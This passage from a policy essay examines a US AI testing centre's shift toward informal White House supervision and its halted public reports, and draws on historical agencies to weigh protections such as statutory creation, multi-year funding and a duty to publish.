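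White House officials had been involved in running the centre for some time. In April, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to manage it jointly with his department, a senior Commerce official told The Information, according to Reuters. Under the plan reported in October, the three CAISSI officials moving to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

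In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. The centre was still working that autumn, when developers told it about their cryptography findings, but the administration doesn't appear to have announced a permanent director since.

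### Two ways to read the move toward the White House

Critics fear that officials close to the president could soften or suppress findings to please technology companies. The timing gives them some support, since White House officials began helping to manage the centre in April and its public reports stopped in June. Nobody has shown that one caused the other. Officials may have had security reasons to stop publishing, though the centre had published assessments before.

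The choice of supervisors is also awkward. Cairncross's office took part in both the June request to OpenAI and the September request about British testers, so he has his own reasons to want particular results from the centre, or to get them before anyone else.

The informality may be a bigger problem than the move. Congress can question a unit's director about a written order, but questioning anyone about a phone call is much harder. Formally, CAISSI's staff answer to Raman and, above him, to Lutnick. If they also answer to a White House office, outsiders can't tell who decided to hold back a report. Simon expected the formal chain of command to prevail when two superiors disagree, but staff could easily follow an informal superior who speaks for the president instead.

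The more hopeful reading is that the centre was too weak where it was. The June executive order on testing frontier models gave it no role, and a White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios had already told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, which gives some reason to expect this of him.

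Tom Ridge's closeness to the president didn't help him much when a department stood to lose something, but the centre needs less than he did. It mostly needs somebody powerful to read its results before a model comes out, and it doesn't have to merge agencies or direct the Pentagon. The White House is a good place to find such a person, but the centre has competition there. Four officials lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority either (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

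Both readings could be right, since the centre could gain influence over private decisions while the public learns less about the models it tests. That may suit a president who wants good advice, but it serves hospitals, customers and foreign governments poorly because they depend on what the centre publishes. The trade-off may be avoidable, because H.R. 9363 would guarantee the director a place in White House discussions while leaving the centre inside NIST.

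The centre's next budget and next public report will help show whether it can survive and stay independent. An assessment that embarrassed a leading American developer would be strong evidence of independence. Its 2025 report on DeepSeek is weaker evidence, because criticism of a Chinese company was welcome in Washington.

### Surviving by saying less

Studies of survival count a timid agency as a success. A unit that learns which findings annoy ministers and stops reporting them may last for decades and be counted the same as one that kept reporting them.

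Unwelcome findings can endanger a unit. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a research office in the US Agriculture Department, angered some members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts and upset Southern conservatives with a survey of a Mississippi community that touched on race. When a new administration took office in 1953, the agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and gave its work to two other services. Lewis cites the case as an example of opponents waiting for their chance.

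Ministers can also punish a body without closing it. In 2000, after a series of food scares, Britain's Labour government set up the Food Standards Agency to separate food safety from the ministry that promoted farming. The agency soon contradicted ministers on the health benefits of organic food. In 2010 a new government reportedly considered abolishing it. Greasley and Hanretty recount that the agency survived but lost responsibility for food labelling, where it had argued against retailers' interests. It also lost the job of checking that food is what the label claims. After suppliers passed off horse meat as beef in ready meals, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes.

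More encouragingly, ministers backed away from abolishing the agency, and Greasley and Hanretty think the need for public confidence in food saved it. A tester that people trust is hard to close. But a unit builds that trust largely in public, and CAISSI currently has few ways to do so.

UK AISI has kept publishing, and its November letter to Burnham was far from reassuring about current safety techniques. As far as anyone outside government knows, though, the institute hasn't yet had to give a prime minister unwelcome news about a company he was courting.

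### Which protections help

Lewis's second article compares several ways of insulating an American agency from the president. Its estimates can be turned into rough multiples of an agency's expected lifetime:

| Protection | Share of agencies that had it | Estimated effect on lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory creation | 42% | 1.6 times as long |
| Budget request outside the White House's normal review | 9% | 4.1 times as long |
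| Members from both parties | 5% | 3.2 times as long |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 14% | 1.5 times as long, but possibly no effect |

The two largest effects are based on only a few agencies, and those agencies were unusual. For example, the budget group includes government corporations and bodies that belong to Congress or the courts, which presidents would find hard to close anyway.

Fixed terms have the weakest support and may protect independence less than people hope. Lewis cites research by Snyder and Weingast, who found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board, just by filling seats as they came free. A president may also ignore the terms. The National Science Board, which oversees the main US funder of basic science, was created by statute, and its members serve six-year terms. The California Tech's *All 22 National Science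 Board Members Removed* (2026) reported that all 22 members were dismissed by email on 24 April 2026, with no explanation, although the law kept the board itself in existence.

A fixed term could still have helped at CAISI if the law had also required a stated reason for dismissal. The administration might have removed Burns anyway, but the public would have had an official reason instead of two conflicting anonymous accounts. A fixed term would not have kept Fall, who left voluntarily.

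The effect of multi-year funding is harder to assess because none of these studies tested it directly. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed by declining to renew its annual funding, suggests why it could help. If the office had already had five years of funding in place, opponents would have had to pass a measure to take the money back. H.R. 9363 would leave the centre's funding to yearly votes.

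A duty to publish protects independence more directly than survival, and the survival studies didn't test it either. When CAISSI stopped publishing in June, it broke no promise Congress could cite, and lawmakers didn't start asking questions until August. With a legal deadline for each assessment, they would have noticed the first missing report at once. An administration could still delay a report for security reasons or pressure its authors, so the law should require at least a notice that names the model and gives the reason for withholding the rest.

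The NTSB has most of these protections. It has its own statute, publishes its reports, and sends its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time. Its members serve five-year terms, and only a limited number can come from one party. These protections are far from perfect, since Trump removed the vice-chair in May 2025 before his term ended. But the board kept investigating and publishing, while the Cyber Safety Review Board, which did similar work without any of this legal backing, had stopped four months earlier.

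Parliament could pass one short act that gives UK AISI a statutory basis, several years of funding and a duty to publish. None of these would require developers to do anything, so ministers could support them and still prefer voluntary testing.
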